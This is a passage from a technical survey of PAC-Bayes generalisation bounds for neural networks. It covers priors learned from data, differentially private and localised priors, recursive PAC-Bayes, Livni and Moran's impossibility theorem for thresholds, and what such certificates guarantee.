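The examples used to learn the prior must therefore account for more than their proportional share of the information. The gain must also outweigh the increase in the confidence term, which is now divided by fewer examples, and any increase in the average loss from leaving S₁ out.

A learner that treats all its examples alike can never meet this condition. Independent examples together give at least as much information about the output as the sum of what they give separately, so a fraction α of them gives at most a fraction α of the total information. For such a learner, a prior learned from part of the data can make up for not knowing D, but it can't beat the oracle prior.

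Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a learning problem by changing an example from Nagarajan and Kolter. A linear classifier learns from 100 training examples. Each input consists of a signal, which is a fixed vector times the label (+1 or −1), and 1,000 coordinates of noise. The learner starts from zero weights and goes through the examples once. At step t, it adds the t-th input times its label, divided by t, to the weights, so the first example has 100 times as much influence as the last. At the end, the learner adds Gaussian noise to the weights on the 1,000 noise coordinates.

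The classifier is accurate because the signals add up, but the noise from the first few examples remains in its weights. With the noise that the learner adds set to a variance of 1, the output carries

500 · ln(1 + 0.064 · Σ 1/t²) nats

of information about the sample, where the sum runs over the examples not in the prior. For all 100 examples the sum is 1.63 and the information is about 50 nats. At zero training error the best β is 1/2, and at δ = 0.05 the linear bound is 2 · (50 + 3)/100 ≈ 1.1, so the oracle prior gives a vacuous bound. When the first 24 examples are in the prior, the sum over the other 76 is only 0.031 and about 1 nat remains. Dziugaite and colleagues put the bound at no more than about 0.15, and the formula gives 0.105. The first 24 examples account for 98% of the information. (The paper lists a variance of 4 for the added noise, but only a variance of 1 reproduces the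 published 1.1 and makes 24 the best number of examples.)

The oracle prior's bound is vacuous here partly because it is linear. For the same 50 nats on 100 examples, the kl form gives about 0.43, which is below 1 but hardly better than guessing. When the prior is learned from the first 24 examples, the kl form gives about 0.09. In both forms, the learned prior gives a much tighter bound than the oracle prior, even though the oracle prior is chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

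### Priors for networks trained by gradient descent

Dziugaite and colleagues then looked for the same effect in neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where the early steps also strongly influence the final weights. They trained each network on all the data and the prior's centre on only the first αm examples. Both runs started from the same random weights and processed the shared examples in the same order, so they were identical until the full run went beyond those examples. The prior may use this order because the order, like the initial weights, does not depend on the content of the examples.

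They also estimated how much closer to the trained weights a prior could get with knowledge of D. They gave the prior a "ghost sample", fresh data from the same distribution, in place of the examples it was not allowed to see. At small α, the ghost sample brought the prior's centre closer to the trained weights. From α = 0.4 on, when the prior was trained on at least 40% of the data, it made no noticeable difference in any of the three experiments.

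The certificates used no ghost sample. The posterior was a Gaussian centred on the weights found by SGD, and the best bound on MNIST was about 11%, compared with the 46% that Zhou and colleagues obtained by compression. In all three experiments the best α was above zero. The bound became looser when SGD continued to a lower training error, probably because the prior cannot predict how the weights move late in training.

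Learning the centre also makes a poor choice of widths less harmful. In a hypothetical calculation, Dziugaite and colleagues gave every weight in the prior the best possible width for the given posterior. The result is not a valid bound, but it shows the most that a better choice of widths could help. The optimal widths helped substantially at α = 0, but made little or no difference at the values of α that gave the best bounds.

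Training the posterior to minimise the bound itself gives lower certificates. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues trained the prior's centre in the ordinary way on half of the data, using dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Without it, the prior overfitted easily. They started the posterior at the prior, then used gradient descent to adjust its centres and widths to minimise a relaxed version of the kl form. The final certificates use the kl form itself, with the same sampling procedure and confidence level as Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bounds.

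In the table, the fully connected network has two hidden layers of 600 units and distinguishes all ten digits. The test errors are for the noisy networks.

| Data and network | Where the prior's centre comes from | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (Dziugaite and colleagues) | random initial weights | 0.116 | 0.303 |
| MNIST, fully connected (Dziugaite and colleagues) | 70% of the data | 0.022 | 0.031 |
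| MNIST, fully connected (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | random initial weights | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| MNIST, fully connected (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | 50% of the data | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, convolutional (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | random initial weights | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| MNIST, convolutional (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | 50% of the data | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | 50% of the data | 0.169 | 0.195 |
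| CIFAR-10, 15 layers (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | 70% of the data | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 (Dziugaite and colleagues) | up to about 90% of the data | about 0.20 | about 0.23 |

Learning the prior from data reduced the fully connected network's certificate about tenfold in both studies. In Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' runs, the divergence fell from about 8,300 nats over 60,000 examples to about 30 nats over 30,000.

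A 2019 preprint by Omar Rivasplata, Vikram Tankasali and Csaba Szepesvári had reported a bound of 0.023 for the same fully connected network with a prior centred on random weights. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce this, even after corresponding with the authors, and obtained 0.303. Rivasplata and Szepesvári also co-wrote *Tighter Risk Certificates*, whose figure of 0.316 supports the higher value.

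The learned priors are so good that the posterior hardly improves on them. On MNIST, the network at the centre of the prior had a test error of 0.020 before the second stage of training, and the final noisy network had the same error. The 15-layer CIFAR-10 network has about 13 million weights, but the KL divergence between its posterior and prior was only about 4.5 nats when 70% of the data was used to learn the prior. Its test error fell from 0.149 to 0.148. For ResNet-20, with 5,000 images left for the bound, the logarithmic term alone would add about 0.02 to an error of 0.20, which is most of the gap between the error and the bound.

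García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, object that on CIFAR-10 this amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data, with PAC-Bayes machinery on top. They therefore kept a prior centred on random initial weights and improved the optimisation instead. One of their contributions is a new relaxation of the kl form,

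R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + K/m + √(2 r(Q) K/m), where K = KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ),

which is tighter than the earlier relaxations when the training error and K/m are small. Another is a way to follow the gradient of the kl form directly, without any relaxation.

On MNIST, with the same fully connected architecture, these changes reduced the certificate from 0.425 to between 0.335 and 0.356. After García-Pérez and colleagues also tuned the weight of the divergence during training, the old and new methods all reached 0.315, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained with a random prior. Better optimisation therefore lowered the certificate, but could not make up for the distance between the random weights and the trained ones.

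On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues obtained a certificate of 0.738 for a four-layer network with 9,946 weights, compared with an error of 0.9 for random guessing. Their claim that their CIFAR-10 bounds are the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks holds only for priors that use no data, as the table shows. For their larger networks, the optimiser left the posterior equal to the prior, so the divergence was zero, and the bound was vacuous.

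### Localised priors

A split takes examples away from the bound, so several groups have looked for priors that reflect the data while all m examples still count. Olivier Catoni, and later Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor, used a prior that depends on D but which nobody has to compute. Let μ be a base distribution over hypotheses and τ a positive number. The posterior and the prior are

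Q(h) ∝ μ(h) · e^(−τ r(h)) and P(h) ∝ μ(h) · e^(−τ R(h)).

This is the Gibbs posterior. The prior has the same form, with the true risk in place of the empirical risk, and is called localised. Both distributions concentrate more strongly on low-risk hypotheses as τ increases.

The divergence between them has an upper limit that does not contain D. Substituting the definitions gives

KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q) = τ · (R(Q) − r(Q)) + τ · (r(P) − R(P)).

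KL(P‖Q) is not negative, so one can drop it. With L = ln(2√m/δ), the PAC-Bayes theorem limits the first gap on the right to √((KL(Q‖P) + L)/(2m)). The same theorem, applied to P itself, limits the second gap to √(L/(2m)), because the divergence of P from itself is zero. The result is an inequality with KL(Q‖P) on both sides, and solving it gives

KL(Q‖P) ≤ τ²/(2m) + τ · √(2L/m).

With m = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and τ = 3,000, the right-hand side is about 130 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.03. At τ = m, the right-hand side is about 31,000 nats and the penalty is 0.5. At τ = 2m, the bound is vacuous.

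The weakness of this limit on the divergence is that it holds for every data distribution, including one with random labels. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) tested the effect of this on MNIST in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*. With random labels, the network started to memorise them once τ approached the number of training examples, and the bound correctly became vacuous there. With the real labels, the training error went to zero as τ grew, and the gap between training and test error shrank again beyond τ = 10⁶. The localised bound was still vacuous at these values because its limit on the divergence is the same for real and random labels. Dziugaite and Roy conclude that the bound "gives up too much" by replacing the actual divergence with a limit that covers the worst distribution.

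### Differentially private priors

Dziugaite and Roy's own method keeps the actual divergence and lets the prior depend on the whole sample, as long as no single example influences it much. Differential privacy makes this condition precise. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε.

Cynthia Dwork and co-workers had proved in 2015 that the output of such an algorithm behaves almost as if it were independent of the sample. An event that has probability p for an independent output has a probability of at most e^k · p + δ/2 for the private one, where k = mε²/2 + ε√(m ln(4/δ)/2). In the PAC-Bayes theorem, the relevant event is that the bound fails. To keep its total probability below δ, one applies the theorem with failure probability e^(−k) · δ/2, which adds k nats and a further ln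 2 to the divergence:

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√m/δ) + mε²/2 + ε√(m ln(4/δ)/2)) / m.

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, k is about 7 nats at ε = 0.01, 340 at ε = 0.1 and 30,000 at ε = 1. A useful bound therefore needs an ε well below 1, which limits how closely the prior can fit the data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, drawing one set of weights with probability proportional to μ(h) · e^(−τ · loss) is private with ε = 2τ/m, so an ε of 0.1 limits τ to 3,000.

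In the MNIST experiment, Dziugaite and Roy drew the prior's centre at τ = 1,000, which added about one percentage point to the bound. They then trained the posterior around that centre at higher values of τ.

| τ for the posterior | Test error | Bound with private prior | Localised bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 1 |

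The private prior does better in every row, but its bound is still loose. At τ = 300,000 its bound was vacuous too, partly because Dziugaite and Roy could only estimate an upper limit on the divergence, and this estimate became very loose. The localised bound became vacuous at a smaller τ than the formula above suggests, probably because the training loss had a range larger than 1, which has the same effect as a larger τ.

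These numbers are also valid only if the prior was close enough to a private one, which nobody can check. Sampling exactly from the private distribution is impossible for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGD with added Gaussian noise), whose output approaches that distribution only in the long run. They proved that a close enough prior still gives a valid bound, and they found no case in which the bound fell below the test error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later used the same architecture with a plain data split, which needs no such assumption, and obtained a certificate of 0.028 with a test error of 0.020.

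Rivasplata and colleagues, whose bound with KL/√m allows a prior that depends on the sample, follow a more direct route. The PAC-Bayes proof needs an independent prior only to limit the average of the exponential. For a prior proportional to μ(h) · e^(−γ r(h)), they limit this average by using the fact that a single example barely changes such a distribution. The bound is

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + 2(1 + 2γ/√m) + ln((1 + √e)/δ)) / √m.

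The prior can use every example, and Q may equal P, which makes the divergence zero. But the penalty then contains the term 4γ/m, which reaches 1 at γ = m/4. A prior that fits the sample closely through a large γ therefore makes this bound vacuous, just as a large τ does for the localised bound.

### Updating the prior several times

Wu and colleagues start from a different weakness of the plain split. The bound treats a prior trained on 100 examples in the same way as one trained on 30,000, and it discards everything that the first part of the data reveals about the prior's own risk. Mhammedi and co-workers had partly addressed this in 2019. They trained a reference predictor h* on the first part of the data and wrote the risk of Q as

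R(Q) = (R(Q) − R(h*)) + R(h*).

If Q and h* make mostly the same mistakes, the difference in brackets varies little from example to example, so a few examples are enough to estimate it accurately. The last term has no KL penalty because it involves a single fixed predictor. But both terms still use only the second part of the data.

Recursive PAC-Bayes replaces h* by the prior itself and gives it a weight γ below 1:

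R(Q) = (R(Q) − γR(P)) + γR(P).

The prior P was learned from data, so it is also a posterior relative to an earlier prior P₀ that used no data. A posterior may depend on the examples in its bound, so the bound on R(P) can use all m examples, including those used to learn P. This step can be repeated by replacing P₀ with a prior learned from a smaller part of the data, and so on.

For MNIST, Wu and colleagues split the 60,000 images into eight parts of 469, 469, 937, 1,875, 3,750, 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000. The distribution at each stage depends on the parts up to that stage. They use the current part and all later ones to estimate its loss minus γ times the previous distribution's loss, so each part is used both to train a distribution and to bound its risk. With γ = 1/2, this difference is −1/2, 0, 1/2 or 1 on each example. Wu and colleagues decompose it into three binary quantities and apply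 the kl form to each.

At each stage, the new bound is the bound on the difference plus half the previous bound. In the last stage this gives 0.074 + 0.166/2 ≈ 0.158. The first bound was 0.612, and by the last stage only 1/128 of its looseness remains. The divergence is largest early on, at about 1,850 nats in the second stage, and falls to about 18 nats in the last.

| Method on MNIST | Test error | Bound |
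|---|---|---|
| Prior without data, all examples in the bound | 0.335 | 0.457 |
| Prior from half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 |
| Prior from half the data, with reference predictor | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| Recursive, two stages | 0.139 | 0.321 |
| Recursive, eight stages | 0.097 | 0.158 |

The ranking is similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the bound is 0.242 with eight stages and 0.342 for the reference predictor. The two-stage bound does not beat the reference predictor's on either data set, because it still includes half of the first bound, which is loose.

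All of these networks fit MNIST poorly, though. The half-data prior led to a test error of 0.371, whereas the half-data prior of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues led to a test error of 0.020 and a certificate of 0.028. The experiment therefore does not show whether recursion would improve on a well-trained prior, whose certificate is already within one percentage point of the test error.

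## Learning problems in which every prior fails

In most of the cases so far, a better prior improved a vacuous bound. But some learners that work have no legitimate prior that gives them a good bound. Livni and Moran (2020) proved this in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, using one of the easiest problems in learning theory.

### Thresholds on a line

The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to n. The threshold h_k labels every number up to k as −1 and every number above k as +1, and one of these thresholds labels all inputs correctly. The learner sees m labelled numbers and returns any threshold that agrees with them.

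Such a learner needs very few examples. It is wrong only on inputs between its threshold and the true one. Its error can exceed a quarter only if the sample missed the quarter of the probability nearest the true threshold on one side. With m examples, the chance of that is at most 2 · 0.75^m, which is below 1% from 19 examples on, however large n is. Livni and Moran put the number at fewer than 50 examples.

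Their theorem concerns PAC-Bayes bounds for the same problem. Take any learner, with posterior Q_S after a sample S of m examples, and any number N. If n is large enough, there is a distribution D, with labels from a threshold, such that for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

KL(Q_S‖P) > N or R(Q_S) > 1/4.

The theorem holds even when the prior depends on D, so the oracle prior fails too. It also covers every kind of posterior, so adding noise to the output doesn't help, although it does remove the infinite divergence of a noiseless network.

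If a learner has risk below 1/4 with 99% probability, the theorem guarantees a divergence above N on only about 5% of samples (1/16 minus 1/100), so the failure may be confined to atypical samples. But that 5% is enough to stop a PAC-Bayes bound from proving, with 99% confidence, what the elementary argument proves with 19 examples.

Livni and Moran apply this to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest example. On threshold problems the rule labels every training example correctly, so it learns quickly. Any learner for which PAC-Bayes bounds work must therefore have high risk on some threshold problem that nearest neighbour solves.

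### Why no prior can cover every position

The first step of the proof is to find inputs on which the learner behaves predictably. For each set of m+1 inputs, the proof records the rounded probability that the posterior labels one input +1 after training on the others. The record covers each choice of the left-out input and every ordering and labelling of the rest. Ramsey's theorem, a result in combinatorics, states that every large enough structure contains an orderly part. Because there are finitely many possible records, the theorem gives a large set of k inputs in which every choice of m+1 inputs has the same record. On this set, apart from rounding, the learner's predictions depend on the order of its examples but not on their values.

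Let D draw inputs uniformly from this set, with the label −1 on the lower half and +1 on the upper half. The probability that the posterior labels a new input +1 depends only on how many examples lie below it. If this probability barely changes from the lowest position to the highest, the predictor labels both halves almost alike and has a risk of nearly 1/2. Otherwise the probability must jump at one of the examples by at least γ/(2m), where γ is 1/4 in the version above.

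If the other examples stay fixed and this one moves between its neighbours, the order does not change, so the jump keeps its height and moves with the example. All positions in the gap are equally likely, and with probability at least 7/8 the gap contains at least k/(8(m+1)²) positions.

A single prior cannot be close to the posteriors for all these positions. Suppose we draw r hypotheses from a posterior and use their average vote in a binary search for the jump. If r is a suitable multiple of m²/γ² (times a very slowly growing factor), the search finds the right position at least half the time. The search can end at only one odd-numbered position, so if the r hypotheses come from the prior instead, the probabilities of ending at each of these positions add up to at most 1. With M positions, most of them have a probability of at most 4/M.

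By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between r draws from the posterior and r draws from the prior is then at least about (1/2) ln M. The divergence for r independent draws is r times the divergence for one. So for every prior, KL(Q_S‖P) is at least about ln M/(2r) for at least a quarter of the positions, and this lower bound tends to infinity with n. Combining the probabilities 1/4 and 7/8 gives at least 1/8, so the 1/16 in the theorem is conservative.

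### The order of choice

In this proof the learner is fixed first, then the distribution, then the prior. The result would be false if the distribution of the inputs were fixed before the learner. Someone who knows that distribution can pick 20 thresholds such that every other threshold disagrees with one of them on at most 2.5% of inputs. The learner then chooses among these 20, and a uniform prior over them gives a divergence of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats. With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 2.5%, the kl form gives a bound of about 0.054 for every n.

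A learner that doesn't know the distribution can only guess which thresholds to favour, and that guess will be bad for some distribution. For example, let the inputs be 64-bit numbers, so n = 2^64, and let m = 50. Suppose the learner returns its largest negative example. If the inputs are uniform and the true threshold is in the middle, the output varies from sample to sample, and even the oracle prior has an average divergence of about ln(n/m) + 1 ≈ 41 nats.

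A better learner returns, among the thresholds that fit the sample, the one divisible by the highest power of 2. On this distribution it always returns the midpoint, so the divergence from a prior on the midpoint is zero. But if the inputs are themselves powers of 2, its output reveals the smallest positive example. The average divergence from the oracle prior is then about ln(log₂(n)/m) + 1 when log₂ n is much larger than m. For 64-bit numbers it is only about 1.3 nats, but it grows without bound as n increases. Rounding the exponents as well would reduce the dependence on n by another logarithm, but by Livni and Moran's theorem no such refinement removes it entirely.

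In *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023) classify learning problems by this order of choice. They ask which hypothesis classes have a learner whose divergence from the prior becomes negligible compared with m, with probability approaching 1.

If the prior may depend on D, these are exactly the classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on every learner by presenting inputs one at a time. For thresholds on n possible inputs, the adversary can force about log₂ n mistakes by presenting the middle of the range still in doubt and declaring every prediction wrong. The dimension is therefore infinite if the inputs can be any whole number. *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms* (2022) also lists closeness to such a prior among the properties that characterise these classes.

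A single prior can work for every distribution only if the class is learnable with ε-differential privacy, which is a stricter condition. For each sample size m, such a class has a prior under which the hypotheses that fit each possible sample have a total probability of at least 1/q(m), where q is a polynomial. If the learner draws from this prior until a hypothesis fits, the divergence is at most ln q(m). Linear classifiers with a margin (an empty strip around the boundary) meet the condition, but thresholds on the whole line do not.

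Moran and colleagues prove that any learner that does slightly better than guessing and has bounded average divergence from one fixed prior can be turned into an accurate learner whose divergence grows only as ln m. Thresholds on the whole line have no such accurate learner, so they have no such weak learner either.

The table also uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, and any class with a finite VC dimension is learnable in the ordinary sense.

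| Order of choice | Classes with a small divergence | Thresholds on all whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Learner and prior, then distribution | learnable with ε-differential privacy | no |
| Learner, then distribution, then prior | finite Littlestone dimension | no |
| Distribution of inputs, then learner and prior | finite VC dimension | yes |

### How large the domain has to be

The theorem guarantees little for numbers that a computer can store. The orderly set in the proof has at least log^(m)(n) / (10m/γ)^(3m) inputs, where log^(m) means taking the logarithm m times in a row. For 64-bit numbers, five base-2 logarithms bring n below 1. For the theorem to be useful with 19 examples, n would have to be so large that 19 logarithms in a row still left a number above 10^164.

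A uniform prior over all 2^64 thresholds works well in practice. Its divergence is 44 nats, so with 1,000 examples and no training errors, the kl form gives a bound of 0.05.

Livni and Moran call this mild dependence on n perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. The theorem implies that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to log* n, the number of times the logarithm must be applied to bring n down to 1 or less. For 64-bit numbers, log* n is 5. They leave open whether a PAC-Bayes bound could succeed with about log* n examples, and they point to differentially private learners for thresholds, which need roughly (log* n)² examples, as a source of ideas.

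The result therefore limits what PAC-Bayes theory can prove about a class of problems, but it does not explain why a bound on a particular network is vacuous. Researchers have still looked for bounds that avoid this limit.

The simplest workaround is to split the data. With 100 examples, a learner can choose a threshold using the first 50 and put both P and Q on it. The divergence is then zero, and if the threshold makes no mistakes on the other 50, the kl form bounds its risk by 0.11 for every n. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because this prior depends on the sample. But the bound is in effect an ordinary test on held-out data, as it was on CIFAR-10.

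### Priors that see a larger sample

Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, pair each of the m training examples with an example from an imagined second sample, called a ghost sample. They let the prior depend on all m pairs, but not on which member of each pair is the real training example.

The standard proof needs a prior that stays fixed while the sample varies. Here the pairs are fixed, and the only randomness is in the m coin flips that decide which member of each pair is real. The prior doesn't depend on the flips, so the same exchange of averages is valid.

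Letting the prior depend on the 2m inputs in the pairs solves the threshold problem. If the learner returns its largest negative example, its output is always one of these inputs or the threshold below all of them. A uniform prior over these 2m+1 thresholds gives a divergence of at most ln(2m+1), or 7.6 nats for 1,000 examples, whatever n is. Sliding the decisive example no longer matters, because the prior depends on its final position. The nearest-neighbour rule puts its boundary halfway between two examples, so its divergence is at most about 2 ln(2m). For any class of VC dimension d, Grünwald and colleagues construct a learner that fits its sample and has a divergence of at most d ln(2m).

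The divergence is also finite for every deterministic learner, including a noiseless network. There are only 2^m ways to choose the real examples from the pairs, so a uniform prior over the resulting outputs gives at most m ln 2 nats. The average divergence for the best prior of this kind is the conditional mutual information, which Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou introduced in 2020. It never exceeds the ordinary mutual information between sample and output. But a finite divergence can still be too large to be useful. At ln 2 nats per example, the kl form of the bound guarantees an error no better than guessing on a two-class problem.

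The bound by Grünwald and colleagues has large constants. For thresholds, it limits the average risk over samples to about 0.55 with 1,000 examples and about 0.07 with 10,000. For a guarantee with 95% confidence, the confidence term alone stays above 1 until there are about 270,000 examples, whereas the elementary argument needed 19 examples for a risk of 1/4. The advantage of their bound is that its penalty is proportional to KL/m rather than √(KL/m) in favourable problems such as this one.

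The divergence is also an average over ghost samples, which are unavailable in practice. For thresholds, one can bound it by counting outputs, but a deep network would need a different argument.

### Distances other than the KL divergence

Some distances grow less than the KL divergence when Q sits where P has little mass. Amit, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use distances of the following kind. Fix a family of functions on hypotheses, and find the function whose averages under P and Q differ most. If the family contains all functions between 0 and 1, this largest difference is the total variation distance TV. With probability at least 1−δ, for all Q,

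R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( u² · TV(Q,P) + ln(2m/δ)/(2(m−1)) ).

Here u is a uniform convergence bound, meaning that with probability at least 1−δ/2, the gap between risk and empirical risk is at most u for all hypotheses in the class at once. For a class with finite VC dimension, u shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

Amit and colleagues point out that their bounds cover Livni and Moran's example, because linear classifiers have uniform convergence. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, u is about 0.09 for thresholds, and the penalty is at most 0.12 even if TV is 1. TV will usually be close to 1, since no prior can give much probability to every threshold that the learner might return. The prior then contributes nothing, because the guarantee comes from the simplicity of the class, and u alone would have given a slightly better bound.

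This also limits the method for deep networks, whose uniform convergence bounds are usually far above 1. If the bound u were 10, the total variation distance would have to be below 0.01 to bring the penalty under 1. Amit and colleagues leave open how to get such bounds without uniform convergence.

They also give bounds with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. Unlike the KL divergence, it is finite even if P and Q each put all their mass on a different hypothesis. These bounds require a smoothness condition, that the squared gap between risk and empirical risk changes slowly from one hypothesis to a nearby one. For a finite class they give an explicit version, but its penalty contains the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. If any two distinct thresholds are at distance 1, the penalty for 64-bit thresholds and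 1,000 examples can reach 0.63, and it grows with n.

The bound by Kuzborskij and colleagues, which contains the product of KL and TV, does not need uniform convergence, but it seems to help little with thresholds. For a learner that returns a single threshold of small prior probability, TV is almost 1, as it is for trained networks. Randomising the output can lower TV, but according to the survey of results by Moran and colleagues, no learner of thresholds on all whole numbers can make TV approach zero for every distribution, even with a prior that depends on the distribution. This does not prove that the product must be large, and Kuzborskij and colleagues do not discuss thresholds.

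### Stability in place of an information term

Some generalisation bounds use no prior. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) reviews bounds on the generalisation gap of the worst weights that a training run visits. Most of these bounds contain an information term, such as a KL divergence, that measures how strongly the visited weights depend on the data. Nobody has a usable limit on this term for the optimisers used to train deep networks.

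Mario Tuci and co-workers replaced it in 2026 with a stability constant β. They require that changing J training examples changes the loss on any input by at most βJ, on average over the randomness of training. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the run consists of a single hypothesis, their bound on the expected gap between risk and empirical risk reduces to 4β^(1/3).

The ordinary threshold learner fails this test. Moving one example can move the threshold past some input and change the loss there from 0 to 1, so β is 1 and the bound is 4. The learner becomes stable if we divide 10,240 examples into 512 groups of 20, find a threshold that fits each group, and return one of the 512 thresholds at random. Replacing one example then changes only one threshold, so β is 1/512 and the bound is 0.5 for every n and every distribution. This learner is also accurate, with an average risk below 5%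 if each threshold is set at its group's largest negative example.

Livni and Moran's theorem also applies to this learner, so for some data distribution its posterior is far from every prior, even though its predictions are stable.

The replacement guarantee holds only on average over samples and requires a proof that the training algorithm is stable. The cube root also makes the bound weak, since a gap of 0.1 would require β = 1/64,000. For a single output, the older stability theory of Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff limits the expected gap to β itself. The newer bound is looser because it also covers every other point that a longer training run visits. Leroux and colleagues recommend the PAC-Bayes bounds when a tight prior is available, and the stability bounds when nobody can control the information term.

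### Splitting the divergence into blocks

Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, give a simple example in which the divergence is infinite for every prior fixed in advance. The data are m draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, the learner returns their average, and the loss is the squared distance to a new draw, capped at 1. The divergence is infinite because the output is a single number that varies continuously with the sample.

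Frey and colleagues divide the sample into blocks. For each block, they hold that block fixed, average the output's distribution over the rest of the data, and measure the result's divergence from the prior. The sum of these divergences replaces the usual divergence. If the prior matches the average distribution of the output, the sum is about 0.5 nats for blocks of one example, 0.69 nats for two halves, and infinite when the whole sample is one block. With 100 examples and blocks of one, the expected gap between risk and empirical risk is at most 0.05.

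Blocks do not solve the problem for the threshold learner that returns its largest negative example. If the inputs are uniform over k numbers, with k much larger than m, the sum over single examples is about ln(k/m), only about 1 nat less than the usual divergence. The sum stays large because one example determines the output completely, whereas in the averaging problem each example influences the output only slightly, so little divergence remains once the others are averaged out.

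The block divergences depend on the data distribution, so a learner who knows nothing about it cannot compute them. The bound also limits only the gap averaged over samples, hence the name "MAC" (mean approximately correct). Frey and colleagues prove that this second restriction is hard to remove, because in general no high-probability bound of this form can depend only logarithmically on 1/δ and also shrink faster than 1/ln m whenever the average version shrinks as 1/√m.

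## What a PAC-Bayes certificate can be relied on for

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.028 for an MNIST network, using a prior learned from half the data. This certificate limits the average error of networks drawn from Q on new images from the distribution that produced the sample. The confidence level describes the procedure. At most a fraction δ of possible samples would give a certificate below the true risk. A laboratory that publishes twenty certificates at 95% confidence should be prepared for one of them to be wrong.

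### Which predictor and which data

The theorem does not cover the single network at the centre of Q, which people normally deploy instead of the Gibbs predictor. In one MNIST run by García-Pérez and colleagues, the noisy networks drawn from Q misclassified 16.3% of the test images, the central network 9.6%, and a vote among many noisy networks 9.3%. The certified bound on the noisy networks' error was 33.5%. The central network usually predicts better than the noisy ones, as it did here, but no theorem guarantees this. A Gaussian in many dimensions almost never draws weights close to its centre, so the central network could be bad without raising the average error under Q. According to Dziugaite and colleagues, most attempts at non-vacuous bounds for networks trained by SGD fail when they try to remove the noise.

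The vote's risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk, because the vote can be wrong on an input only if predictors holding at least half of Q's mass are wrong there. In the run above, this gives a bound of 67% for a vote that errs on 9.3% of the images. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) looks for more direct bounds on deterministic predictors, especially majority votes.

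If the loss is convex in the parameters, the risk at the mean of Q is no higher than the average risk over Q, so the certificate also covers the mean. Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, uses this for linear control systems with a quadratic cost. The argument does not apply to neural networks, whose error is not convex in the weights. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, instead certify a single controller that they draw from Q and then keep. Their bound replaces KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over Q, with the value of ln(Q/P) at that controller, and δ covers the randomness of both the draw and the sample. An ordinary certificate bounds only the average risk over Q, so if that average is 0.03, up to half of the draws could have a risk of 0.06.

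The guarantee also requires the data in use to come from the same distribution as the training sample. For a loss between 0 and 1, moving to another distribution raises the risk by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, but that distance cannot be determined from the training sample alone. If 5% of the inputs in use come from a new source on which the predictor always fails, a risk of 0.028 becomes 0.077. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* warns that independent, identically distributed examples are probably an unrealistic assumption in health care. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) makes the same point about robots, whose data depend on how they were collected.

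### Why a vacuous value is not a diagnosis

A predictor overfits if it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. Once training is over, the choice of prior affects neither error, but it can determine whether the bound is below 1 or vacuous. Dziugaite and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 examples, and using a prior built from the first 24 brought the bound from above 1 to below it, although the learner and its true error stayed the same.

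No PAC-Bayes bound can show that a predictor overfits. The kl form bounds the true risk from below as well as from above. With a KL divergence of 30 nats, 30,000 examples and an empirical risk of 0.02, it puts the true risk between 0.014 and 0.028. This interval always contains the empirical risk, so it can never rule out that the predictor doesn't overfit at all. A small certificate can rule out severe overfitting, but we can't conclude from a large one that the predictor overfits.

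Certificates built on different priors cannot be relied on to rank models. In Wu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the network with a prior learned from half the data had a lower certificate than the one with a data-free prior, but a higher test error. Using the same prior for both models does not solve the problem, because a certificate is only an upper limit on the true risk. To show that one model has a lower true risk than another, its upper limit must lie below the other's lower limit.

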